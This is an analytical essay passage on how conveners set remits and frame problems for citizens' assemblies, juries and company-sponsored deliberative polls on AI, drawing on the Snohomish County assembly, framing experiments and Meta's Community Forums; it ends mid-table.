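The main dispute about remits is how much a convener should fix in advance. Pfeffer's *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* (2024) draws on interviews with 14 people who had commissioned, organised, advised or studied climate assemblies in at least 14 countries. He first asked them an open question about what an agenda-setter should consider, then asked for their reactions to a prepared list and to one another's conflicting answers, which he kept anonymous.

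This produced ten principles. Members need enough time for each proposal, and the body that receives the proposals needs the power to act on them. The issue should matter to citizens, and policymakers should see a need for change on it and welcome citizens' advice. The timing should leave a real chance of changing something, and the question should involve clear trade-offs. Most groups in society should accept the agenda as legitimate, and the agenda should not constrain members unjustly. The benefits should outweigh the cost.

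The principles conflict, and how people resolve the conflict depends on what they think is holding policy back. Those who believe that the government is willing to act but needs help favour a narrow remit, matched to upcoming decisions and the government's legal powers. Those who believe that the government is the obstacle want an open remit, so that members can question established practice. A narrow remit risks producing only small changes, while an open one risks having no effect at all. Most assemblies mix the two approaches. In the French convention, for example, the government set the target but members had considerable freedom in how to meet it.

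Pfeffer's evidence is what practitioners believe about causes and effects, and he points out that it cannot be used to test whether those beliefs are right. Only two of the 14 practitioners mainly took the second view, and 12 lived in western Europe. A sample with more activists might have produced a stronger case for open remits.

Critics of narrow remits go further than his interviewees. Elstub and colleagues report Henry Richardson's argument that a mini-public reveals little of value about the popular will if somebody else sets its agenda, because policymakers never learn which issues matter most to the public. John Parkinson found that tightly drawn agendas can build in assumptions about what people want that many members do not share. The convener's power over such a panel is also hard to see from outside, like the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz described. In the worst cases,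 which Pfeffer also cites, officials have used participation to legitimise decisions they had already taken.

Parkinson himself noted that the more open the process, the vaguer the results and the smaller the chance of practical solutions. Members drawn by lot may also know too little on the first day to choose an agenda well. The citizens' assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia, Canada, met for 26 days on that subject alone, and a panel with three weekends cannot cover all of AI in comparable depth.

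Neither climate assembly settles the matter. The French one had a broad subject and a fairly free hand, and it produced specific proposals in a 460-page report with legal appendices. But it also had a team of lawyers and roughly ten times the British budget. Macron publicly accepted 146 of its 149 proposals, yet when the members met again to grade the government's follow-up, the average mark was about 3 out of 10. The British assembly's remit was also broad, but the committees had fixed its parts, so it doesn't make a good case for either broad remits or control from above.

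How much a panel has to cover is a separate question from who decides what it covers. Pfeffer measures scope by the time members have for each proposal, and by that measure a broad subject can still be manageable. The German assembly on food policy was limited to nine proposals, which forced members to choose between their priorities. A Finnish climate jury was instead asked to appraise 14 policy proposals written by the government, so members had time for each one but almost no say over the agenda.

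Elstub and colleagues propose that the commissioner set a broad remit on something it intends to act on, and that members pick the priorities within it after a first weekend of learning. Their survey gives this some support, since members felt they had learnt a great deal by then. Elstub and colleagues admit that members might fail to narrow the subject enough, use up scarce time trying, or end up far from anything the commissioner cares about. Under this proposal, members rather than the British committees would have chosen which topics to drop, but the commissioner would still have set the 2050 target.

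Governments decide whether most panels happen, except where standing bodies let citizens pick the topic. Pfeffer observes that governments are unlikely to set agendas that challenge them, so open remits will be rarest where the case for them is strongest. Campaigners can commission their own assembly, as a German civil-society organisation did on climate before the 2021 election. Many of the assembly's proposals resembled the new government's coalition agreement, but officials told Pfeffer that the parties had already agreed on those points.

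### What organisers have asked panels on AI

Few panels on AI have been studied as closely as the climate assemblies were, so the wording of the task is often the best evidence of how much the convener settled in advance. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the wording for the assembly in Snohomish County, Washington. The league, a US organisation for civic participation, ran the assembly through its programme Civic Genius. IPPOSI, the Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry, described the subject of its jury when it surveyed its patient members. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* includes the question for an Australian jury.

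| Panel and convener | Question or task | What the wording takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, 2026: county council and Civic Genius | "How should your local government use AI?" | The county will use AI in some form |
| Ireland, 2024: IPPOSI | The public's "perspectives on the use of AI in healthcare in Ireland" | Very little, since it names a subject and poses no choice |
| Australia, 2023: university researchers | "Under what circumstances, if any, should artificial intelligence be used" to detect or diagnose disease | Diagnosis is the use that needs a decision |
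| Two juries on explainable AI: academic researchers | "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" | Organisations will use such systems, and explanations can make them less accurate |

The words "if any" in the Australian question make refusal an ordinary answer. In Snohomish County, members who wanted to refuse had to go against the wording of the question. The question about explanations is closest to what Pfeffer's interviewees recommended, because it leaves the engineering to experts and asks citizens to weigh two things they value. A regulator could use the answer directly. But a juror who thinks that no machine should make the decision would have trouble expressing that view with a yes or a no.

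IPPOSI's task was much looser. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, IPPOSI received 371 detailed applications, and an independent process selected 24 jurors at random to match census data. They attended six online sessions with experts, then met for a weekend in November 2024 to write recommendations. An independent panel oversaw the work and an outside team ran the discussions. The jurors approved 25 recommendations, asked for strong legislation, and wrote that AI "should always work alongside humans", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). They also called AI's arrival in health care "a defining opportunity for Ireland". IPPOSI, which brings patients together with industry, might welcome both messages, but nothing in the task pointed jurors towards them, and strong legislation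 does not obviously favour industry. No ministry had commissioned the jury, so the jurors sent their conclusions to ministers in an open letter.

Two other European panels also had loose tasks. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry brought together 60 people chosen by lot to say what they wanted from the EU on AI. In November 2023 the advocacy organisation Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI, in which 11 members of the public followed events held around the UK government's AI Safety Summit and then made recommendations. The setting of each panel still narrowed its discussion somewhat. The Belgian panel was advising the EU, which directs attention to what the EU has the power to do, and the British members were responding to talks organised by others. In the EPFL assembly in Switzerland, members chose their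 own issues.

### Snohomish County

In Snohomish County, the organisers chose the format before the topic. *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local paper HeraldNet, reports that Civic Genius was looking for places to hold civic assemblies when an intermediary suggested two county councillors, Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat. The councillors proposed AI, which Nehring thought was pressing but less polarising than other subjects. The council backed the plan three to one, and five foundations paid for the assembly. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, promised that members would "start with a blank page" and write whatever recommendations they wanted.

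Before the assembly began, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". By May the league had dropped that purpose and asked only how local government should use AI. The earlier wording makes efficiency the test of a good answer and leaves privacy or jobs as side constraints.

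During the first weekend, members saw a list of the AI tools that the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one member wanted to know why they were there if the county was already using all this. The radio station's own reporting had helped to prompt the assembly, and its reporter also spoke to the members. Hillary Moralez, a member who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", came to regard that as "completely not an option". She also said that talking to others had taught her how AI could help with services such as translation, so it is unclear how much of her shift came from discussion and how much from a sense that the decision had already been made. Showing members the list was still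 honest, and better than concealing it.

The sharpest complaint about scope was about the environment. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, told KNKX that whenever someone raised the impact of data centres, the facilitators steered the group back to the topic. Youngblood replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls directly. Members did spend some time on data centres, and environmental impact is one of the themes of the final recommendations. Rhodes and a few others wrote a list of environmental recommendations on their own time, and after some back-and-forth the facilitators agreed to print it as a separate appendix.

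Less than three weeks after the assembly's last weekend, the county council imposed an emergency pause of at least six months on data centre development (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The county evidently did have power over data centres, which weakens Youngblood's argument about control. They were off topic because the remit covered the county's own use of AI, and a remit about AI in the county would have included them.

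Members were asked a "how" question, but they also addressed whether the county should use AI at all. Their only unanimous recommendation was that it should "only use AI if" the tool is the best solution after weighing the scale of the problem, accuracy and accountability. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that organisers recruited 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. The article was sponsored by a company whose chief executive had addressed the assembly.

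Some of the other popular proposals were vague. More than 95 per cent supported a recommendation that the county consider the present and future effects on its budget. Members disagreed more about concrete ideas. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time, while others preferred a limit of about 5 per cent. This fits the critics' point that vague remits produce vague recommendations, but the requirement for 80 per cent support probably contributed too, since proposals that commit people to little are easier to pass.

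The threshold also kept a proposal on jobs from passing. It would have told the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of job. It received 79 per cent, which is 23 votes if all 29 members voted, one short of the 24 needed. The final report still listed it as having "broad support", along with several dozen others that had won between half and 80 per cent. When the council received the assembly's work in July 2026, the headline figure was the 35 proposals that had passed the threshold, as in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026).

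## How the problem is described

The remit sets which subjects a panel covers, but the convener still chooses how to describe them. Suppose two panels receive Snohomish County's question, "How should your local government use AI?" One hears that the county is short of staff and that residents wait too long for services, while the other hears that officials are starting to hand decisions about residents to software they don't fully understand. Even if both descriptions were accurate and both panels could discuss any use of AI, the first would probably spend more time on efficiency and the second on oversight and appeals.

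Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame. An equivalence frame puts the same facts in different words. In the best-known demonstration, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option. Both groups were offered the same programmes, each with an expected 200 survivors, so the wording alone produced the 50-point gap.

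An emphasis frame makes some considerations more prominent than others. Describing an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech brings different facts and values to mind than describing it as a matter of public order. Emphasis frames are harder to judge than equivalence frames, because a person who becomes less tolerant of the rally after hearing about the risk of violence may have learnt something relevant. Telling a panel that a scanning tool is "right 95 times in 100" instead of "wrong five times in 100" is an equivalence frame, and an organiser can correct for it by giving both figures. Most framing in public deliberation is emphasis framing, which adding a figure does not correct.

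### The frame around an event and the frames inside it

The political scientist Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, separates the overall frame of a deliberation, which he calls the meta-frame, from the frames within it. The meta-frame comes from the setting, meaning who promotes and pays for the event, where it takes place, and which experts and interest groups get to speak. The frames within the event come from the information material, through its title and opening sentences, the facts it selects, the proposals it lists and the arguments it gives for each. By defining the problem, a frame also suggests a cause, somebody to blame and a remedy, often implicitly.

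Barisione argues that an unintended frame can be just as worrying as deliberate manipulation, because organisers and participants alike may take it for granted and so not notice it.

Barisione's example is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels for two days in 2007. Notre Europe, a think tank founded by the former European Commission president Jacques Delors, started and coordinated the poll. The participants met in the offices of the European institutions. Barisione argues that this setting let those institutions define the problem of pensions, although they had their own policy of keeping older people in work. He would have preferred them to appear as one interested party alongside pensioners' unions and academics.

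Part of Barisione's evidence about the setting is weak. The organisers showed the draft briefing to members of four of the eight political groups in the European Parliament, and he suggests that none of the four held views the Commission would have found unacceptable. But according to his footnote, the four included Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group. They did not include the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

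The briefing itself supports Barisione better. It began by explaining that Europeans were living longer and having fewer children, with "serious implications for the economy". Its only two facts were about the shrinking share of people of working age and the ageing population. One of its questions mentioned the need to avoid "unbearably high contributions and tax rates". It then set out four approaches, with arguments for and against each in parallel columns, and Barisione accepts that this layout was balanced. But only the last four of the 18 arguments were about matters such as fairness to people who had worked for their pensions, the strain of heavy physical jobs, or the risk of ending up poor after a bad investment. He calls this an "economic consequences" frame.

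During the event, opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 per cent, the largest shift among the dozens of questions. The share strongly in favour did not change, so the increase was among moderate supporters and the undecided. Barisione suggests that participants may have heard good arguments and accepted them, or that the frame may have led them there, and he acknowledges that only purpose-built experiments could separate the two explanations. By reading the documents after the event, he can establish whether rival views had a fair chance, but not what changed people's minds or what they said to one another in the small groups. The first explanation is quite plausible here, since an ageing population does make pensions more expensive.

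### Why counterarguments are not enough

The pensions briefing passed the usual test of balance because it gave an argument against every proposal. Barisione objects that an argument and its counterargument can share a frame. If one speaker says that later retirement would save money, and another replies that it would keep young people out of work and so save very little, both treat pensions as a cost. A third speaker who describes a pension as pay that workers have already earned changes what would count as a good answer. Barisione calls this kind of description a counterframe and thinks a fair deliberation needs at least one. He cites experiments in which a free-speech frame made people more tolerant, a public-order frame made them more authoritarian, and hearing both seemed to cancel the effect.

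To find counterframes, he also suggests that organisers ask political parties, unions, researchers and campaign groups how they describe the issue, then sort the answers into a few basic frames, perhaps only two or three. Each frame would then have a speaker at the plenary sessions and be represented when the briefing is written. Independent analysts could also press participants early on to ask "in what different terms might this topic be thought about?"

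This would still let the convener decide which frames count as basic. It also depends on commissioners being willing to have their own view challenged, as Barisione admits. Even so, an outsider can check whether a briefing contains a rival frame much more easily than whether it is neutral.

Framing can also affect how participants treat one another. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, contrast adversarial framing, which turns an issue into a contest between two sides, with deliberative framing, which presents several approaches and the trade-offs of each. Practitioners generally prefer deliberative framing. Barnes (2026), in *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation*, offers principles for writing questions that turn adversarial talk into constructive engagement. However, Pellizzoni (2018), in *Framing (de)politicization in deliberative arenas*, argues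 that the mainstream approach to deliberative democracy overlooks how framing can take the politics out of an issue. For example, a panel looking for a proposal everyone can accept may never ask who benefits from the present arrangement.

### Consensus conferences

Consensus conferences give participants more control over the frame than most formats do, because the lay panel writes the questions that the experts must answer. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed the format in the late 1980s. A typical conference goes like this:

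1. The organiser chooses a technology on which politicians will soon have to decide, and appoints an advisory committee.
2. It invites volunteers and picks a panel that varies in age, sex, education and occupation, leaving out specialists in the subject.
3. The panel reads introductory material and meets for two weekends with a facilitator, during which it writes its main questions.
4. The panel chooses experts from the organiser's list, and can ask for kinds of expertise that the list lacks.
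5. At a public conference lasting several days, the experts answer the panel's questions, and the panel cross-examines them.
6. The panel withdraws to write its report, looking for agreement and recording disagreements that remain.
7. The panel reads the report aloud. The experts may correct errors of fact but cannot touch the judgements, and the report then goes to politicians and the press.

Step 3 takes real power over the agenda away from the organiser. If the introductory material presents a new crop as a way to raise yields, the panel can ask who will own the seeds. But the organiser still chooses the technology, commissions the introductory material and compiles the list of experts. Members who know little about the subject also write their questions soon after reading the organiser's account of it. And a conference about a technology invites the panel to weigh that technology's risks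 and benefits, not to compare it with other ways of meeting the same need.

Conferences on genetically modified (GM) crops illustrate the last problem. Barisione cites Jacques Mirenowicz, who found that the framing of a French citizens' conference on GM crops and food steered its discussion towards national competition. According to Mirenowicz, the organisers of nine other consensus conferences on the same theme around the world did not lead citizens to think about a choice between options such as sustainable agriculture and local food security. The lay panels could have asked about either, but their questions started from the gene technology, so farming came up mainly as the place where it would be used.

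Britain held its first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in November 1994. The Science Museum in London organised it, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which funds research in the field, paid for it. The 16-member lay panel gave the technology qualified support and asked for firm regulation and clear labelling. The funder presumably liked the support more than the conditions, so it doesn't seem to have dictated the result. But the topic suited the funder in a less obvious way, because the panel had only to decide how far, and on what terms, to accept biotechnology. A panel on the future of British farming might have ranked it below cheaper or more familiar methods.

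### Letting the public choose the frame

Nine years later the UK government tried to let the public frame the issue from the start. Before the GM Nation? debate opened, contractors ran nine workshops where members of the public discussed GM crops in their own terms. The organisers drew on these discussions for the debate's material and questions. Hundreds of local meetings were held in June and July 2003, and around 37,000 people returned feedback forms. Of these, 54 per cent said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK.

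The organisers knew that people with strong views were the most likely to turn up, so they also recruited 77 people for small groups that met twice, two weeks apart. Members of these groups became more doubtful about GM crops as they learnt more, though they also became more positive about some possible benefits, such as medical ones. The independent evaluators, led by the social scientist Tom Horlick-Jones, also ran a representative survey, in which just over a third of people opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and many had no firm view. The questions differed, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap must be due to self-selection, which letting the public frame a debate does not prevent.

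The workshops only partly determined how the debate was framed. The evaluators questioned how much of what participants said the organisers kept when they turned it into discussion material. The government also ran separate reviews of the science and the economics, both led by specialists. This left the public debate to deal mainly with attitudes and concerns, as if the public had little to contribute on whether GM crops were safe or worth the money.

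In World Wide Views on Global Warming, by contrast, the organisers framed the problem centrally. On 26 September 2009, ahead of the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, the Danish Board of Technology and its partners gathered about 4,000 people in 38 countries, usually in groups of about 100. Every group received the same information booklet, watched the same videos and voted on the same questions. About nine in ten participants thought it urgent to reach a deal at the summit.

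The Canadian scholar Gwendolyn Blue has criticised the description of climate change that all these groups received, which in her view presented it as a physical problem for scientists to define and international negotiators to solve. People who saw it more as a question of justice, of colonial history or of how they lived on their own land had to set those concerns aside or fit them into a vote on emission targets. She thinks that scholars in the humanities and interpretive social sciences could help organisers offer more than one account. The organisers had a good reason for using only one, since identical material made the votes comparable across countries. Blue's critique shows what the booklet emphasised, but because every site used the same one, nobody can tell how a different description would have changed the votes.

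Organisers who want to present several accounts of a problem still have to notice their own account of it. In *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, a deliberative practitioner and a critical social scientist reflect on a climate deliberation they both helped to run. They made some of their framing decisions more consciously than others, and those decisions affected which viewpoints and alternatives the participants could consider.

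### What experiments have found

The framing experiment closest to a mini-public is by the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, who published it in 2003. They randomly assigned participants to read one of two versions of an article on limiting money in US election campaigns. One version presented the issue as a matter of free speech and the other as a matter of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue in small groups. The frame still shaped opinions after discussion in groups whose members had all read the same version, but its effect disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both. When the researchers contacted people again ten days later, the remaining effects had generally faded.

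Groups in a mini-public resemble the experiment's mixed groups because their members differ in background and opinion, but they also resemble the unmixed groups because everyone has read the same briefing. Which comparison fits better depends on how many other accounts of the issue members bring from home. The experiment was also much shorter than an assembly, and the researchers created the disagreement themselves by handing out opposing articles.

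*The Sophisticated Public (2007)* reports a telephone survey that gave random subsets of the Danish electorate different arguments on several political issues. Positive arguments raised support and negative ones lowered it. Respondents who heard competing frames mostly followed their existing leanings and gave more consistent opinions. The article concludes that deliberation with competing frames helps people form considered opinions, but respondents only heard both sides on the phone and never had to answer anyone who disagreed.

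The other study, *Campaigns do matter* (Beach, Fenger and Senninger, 2025), took place during a real campaign, for Denmark's 2022 referendum on ending its exemption from EU defence cooperation. The researchers ran the same survey experiment five to six weeks before the vote and again in the last week, with separate samples of 3,295 and 3,254 people. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of four arguments, which stressed what Denmark would gain or lose by voting yes or by voting no.

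| Stage of campaign | Arguments about losses | Arguments about gains |
|---|---|---|
| Five to six weeks before the vote | Moved voters in the direction of the argument | Little effect |
| Last week | No framing effect overall, and a backlash among more educated voters against one argument | No effect |

The backlash was against a warning about the consequences of a yes vote. The media had widely discredited the warning by then, and it made better-educated voters more likely to vote yes. Beach and colleagues conclude that the campaign gave voters enough information and opposing arguments to vote according to their own attitudes to the EU. Their samples differed slightly in the share of men but were otherwise very similar, so a change in who answered is an unlikely explanation.

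A panel on AI lacks two of the conditions that helped the Danes. Most Danish voters already had settled attitudes to the EU, and they heard both sides argue for weeks. Members of a panel on AI in hospitals may have no settled view, and they hear the arguments over a few days from speakers the organiser has chosen. This evidence suggests that a warning about losses is most likely to sway members at the start of a deliberation, when they know least.

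Frames don't always influence people, even those who hear only one. Ahonen, Leino and Tiihonen (2025) gave 1,504 people in Finland different justifications for an emissions trading system for road traffic. Acceptance rose marginally when the system was presented as a way to depend less on energy from outside the EU, but not when it was presented as good for the economy or as an effective way to cut emissions. In experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally, competition between frames changed their influence but did not remove it, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. So two frames of equal length in a briefing may not balance if one is much more persuasive.

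The rules of discussion can also act as a frame, by shaping what sort of conversation members think they are having. Barisione suspected this but left it out of his method because nobody can recover it from documents. A Finnish team, Kulha, Leino and Setälä, tested it directly in October 2023. *Inducing lasting changes in climate attitudes and policy support* describes their experiment, in which participants discussed Finland's climate targets under one of three norms, with about 80 people randomly assigned to each. One norm emphasised giving good justifications, another mutual understanding, and the third fair consideration of everyone whose interests were at stake. The researchers surveyed participants before the discussion, straight after it and a month later, along with a control group that did not deliberate. Their conference abstract gives this design but no results. With only about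 ten tables per norm, the experiment would probably miss small differences.

Other Finnish work suggests that such rules matter most when a group already agrees. People who discuss an issue only with those who think alike tend to become more extreme. In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that discussion rules combined with moderation counteracted this in groups discussing the Swedish language in Finland. The result is encouraging for panels that lean one way from the start, but the experiment did not vary the briefing's frame, so it does not show whether such rules make participants less likely to accept that frame.

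### Can mini-publics overcome frames?

The political theorists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argued in a 2014 book chapter that a well-designed mini-public can loosen frames that shut discussion down. They accept that nobody can discuss a public issue without framing it, but they worry about frames that dominate so completely that people forget there are other accounts, or that set people against each other before they have begun to talk. A mini-public can help, they say, because it brings together people who would not normally meet, gives them conflicting information and time to think about it, and expects them to give one another reasons.

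The experiments support this argument best for frames that members bring in from outside. If half the members think of AI as a threat to jobs and half as a medical breakthrough, Druckman and Nelson's results for mixed groups suggest that discussion will weaken both frames. The support is weaker for the convener's own frame, because every member receives it, and an alternative has to come from a member who notices that one is missing. A few members of the French climate convention offered an alternative view of the carbon tax, but street protests had already made that view famous. Members discussing a new technology seldom have such a well-known alternative to draw on.

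Deliberation may also add less than Calvert and Warren hope. *Deliberation and Framing (2018)*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy*, argues that much of its advantage comes from people thinking harder about what they hear, which they can do without formal deliberation. On this account, a good public debate with opposing frames could provide most of the benefit. An assembly would still be useful where no such debate exists, but the convener's frame would also have the least competition there.

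The way a problem is described to a mini-public can also influence people who never took part. In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, Warren and Gastil start from the fact that no citizen can study every issue, so people must decide whose judgement to trust, and existing institutions give them little help. Mini-publics could help because their members are ordinary people who have studied the issue. A voter who relies on a mini-public for that reason also adopts any framing its members failed to notice, without having seen the briefing.

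### The frames used for AI

Public exercises on AI commonly describe it in terms of trade-offs. Researchers asked two citizens' juries, for example, whether AI systems should explain themselves "even if that results in less accurate decisions". The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in medicine and gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Asking about trade-offs helps people state priorities instead of saying they want everything. But the wording of this question implies that explainable systems are less accurate, which is disputed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for many decisions based on structured records, models that people can interpret do about as well as opaque ones, and where she is right, the jurors did not need to choose between accuracy and explanations.

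Governments often prefer to talk about trust and adoption. The UK's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on which it invited public comments, reasoned that building trust would "accelerate the adoption of AI". When the problem is described this way, distrust is an obstacle, and a panel that becomes more suspicious looks like a failure. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to the aim of raising trust in general, because people ought to trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't. A convener who accepted her point would ask which uses of AI deserve trust, and would count a well-founded refusal as a success.

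In February 2025 the US government asked for public comments on an action plan meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Describing AI as a national competition, as Mirenowicz found in the French discussion of GM crops, makes delay look like a loss to a rival. This may be effective, since the Danish voters responded early on to warnings of loss and hardly at all to promises of gain. It also makes some options hard to propose. An assembly member who favours a slower pace first has to explain why her country should fall behind, even if her real concern is whether the systems are safe.

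Descriptions that leave open whether to build the technology at all are rarer, and come mainly from campaigners. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". As a panel briefing, the statement would be as one-sided as the American description, and it barely covers who would gain if the systems turned out to be safe. Together, however, the two would meet Barisione's condition. The American description presents delay as the danger and the institute's presents haste, so a panel that read both would have to decide what was at stake before deciding what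 to do.

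## The list of proposals in company-run forums on AI

Participants in a deliberative poll can rate only the proposals on the organiser's list, so a sponsor with a product to sell has an opportunity to shape the results through that list. Meta has sponsored a series of these polls, called Community Forums, since 2022. The most recent was on AI glasses, which Meta sells. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin, runs the polls and publishes the results in enough detail for outsiders to check which views participants could express.

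### How a Meta forum works

Meta begins by choosing a subject. Under its published criteria, the subject should be significant, pose real dilemmas, and allow for solutions that "affect an entire governance category, not just a single product". This breadth is sensible, since an answer about one product soon goes out of date, but it also makes Meta unlikely to ask a forum whether it should launch a particular product.

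For the 2023 forum on chatbots, Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics together with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies, an online publication whose reporter observed the event. Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many users of its services. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. Most of these received an invitation, and the rest became a control group. In total, 1,545 people took part, 9.4 per cent of those interviewed. YouGov weighted the answers to match each country's population by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but weighting cannot remove any other differences between people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and the rest of the population.

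Stanford and Meta prepare briefing material, and an advisory committee vets it. In 2023 it ran to 50 pages. Each proposal comes with arguments for and against. Participants meet by video in groups of about ten, work through the list and agree on questions, which a panel of experts answers in a session for everyone. Stanford publishes the results of surveys taken before and after the event. Meta receives these results and the main themes of the discussions, then decides what to do.

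### The series so far

After a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people, Meta announced the Community Forums in November 2022 as a tool to help it make decisions about its technologies, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Meta then held five forums with Stanford.

| Forum | Participants | Countries | Subject |
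|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | More than 6,300 | 32 | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds |
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | Principles to guide how generative AI engages with users |
| AI agents, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How agents should personalise their service and interact with users |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 | India, US | How people should use AI agents, and where they see most value in them |
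| AI wearables, November 2025 | 580 | India, US | How expectations of privacy change as wearables spread, and who should set the rules |

AI agents carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip, as well as answer questions. All the subjects in the table take the technology as given and concern how it should behave or who should govern it. In 2024 the forums also moved closer to product design. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes this as a move from foundational principles to specific trade-offs, such as those in personalisation and human-like AI.

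A company's list can still include proposals that the company may not welcome. The 2023 questionnaire included a proposal that developers train chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance. Even before the discussions, participants in each country rated this above 7 out of 10 on average. They gave an average below 5 to letting informed users treat chatbots any way they like, including romantically.

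In the same forum, three proposals concerned a chatbot's use of past conversations "to offer the best user experience". The first allowed this without telling the user, the second required telling the user, and the third also let the user see and delete the history. Between 78 and 88 per cent in each country supported the third. None of the proposals would have stopped chatbots from using past conversations, so anyone who objected to the practice could only give all three low marks.

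A separate group of proposals did include one against personalisation, which said that chatbots should give standardised answers that "do not rely on user data or their online activity". Majorities in all four countries supported it, from 57 per cent in Germany to 65 per cent in the United States. But majorities in all four also supported using people's online activity to personalise answers if the user gave permission. In the United States the two figures were 65 and 71 per cent, so at least a third of the American participants must have supported both. Rating each proposal separately prevents voting cycles, but it also lets majorities support proposals that conflict. If the list had left out the proposal for standardised answers, Meta could have reported clear public support for personalisation.

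### Six companies instead of one

The Industry-Wide Forum began with four sponsors, Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. Sharing sponsorship makes it harder for one company to shape the questions around its own product plans, but all six have an interest in the spread of AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?"

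Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected privacy or had to get approval before finalising an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These views are reasonable, and the companies found them easy to accept, although the caution about medicine and finance did not promote their products. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, commented that participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Stanford planned a second industry forum for 2026, with more companies.

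### What the wearables list allowed people to say

The November 2025 forum on wearables brought together 319 people in the United States and 261 in India. They first considered what AI glasses should be allowed to process and record. Stanford asked twice about three proposals, once for the present and once for ten years ahead, supposing many people wear such glasses by then. The table shows the percentage who supported each proposal, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American participants and its 2026 report on the Indian ones.

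| Proposal | US before | US after | US after, ten years ahead | India before | India after | India after, ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 52.5 | 39.4 | 42.2 |
| The glasses work out what to capture but ask the wearer first | 41.3 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 70.1 | 76.1 | 74.5 |
| The wearer controls processing, and the glasses capture only when told to | 72.5 | 85.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.2 |

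The text of the Indian report puts support for the first proposal after deliberation at 29.4 per cent, but its table gives 39.4, the only figure that makes the column add up to 100.

Few American participants supported glasses that record on their own at the start, and discussion raised opposition from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. Support for user control rose by 13 points, partly because some people who had answered "don't know" in the first questionnaire came to favour it. The share answering "don't know" fell by eight points.

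User control is the strictest of the three proposals, so, as in the setter model, some of its supporters may have wanted to go further. Participants worried about recording people who "may not want to be captured", and many thought that wearers in shared spaces should get consent from others. None of the proposals addresses these concerns, because each divides control between the wearer and the device and gives none to the people being recorded. A participant who thought nobody should film strangers with glasses could rate all three low, but a low rating for user control would look like a preference for less user control.

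The rest of the list was about who should decide how people use the glasses. Participants rated the same candidates for each kind of place, with workplaces and schools added where they applied. The American results, as percentages in support before and after deliberation, were:

| Who should decide | Public places | Work and school | Private places |
|---|---|---|---|
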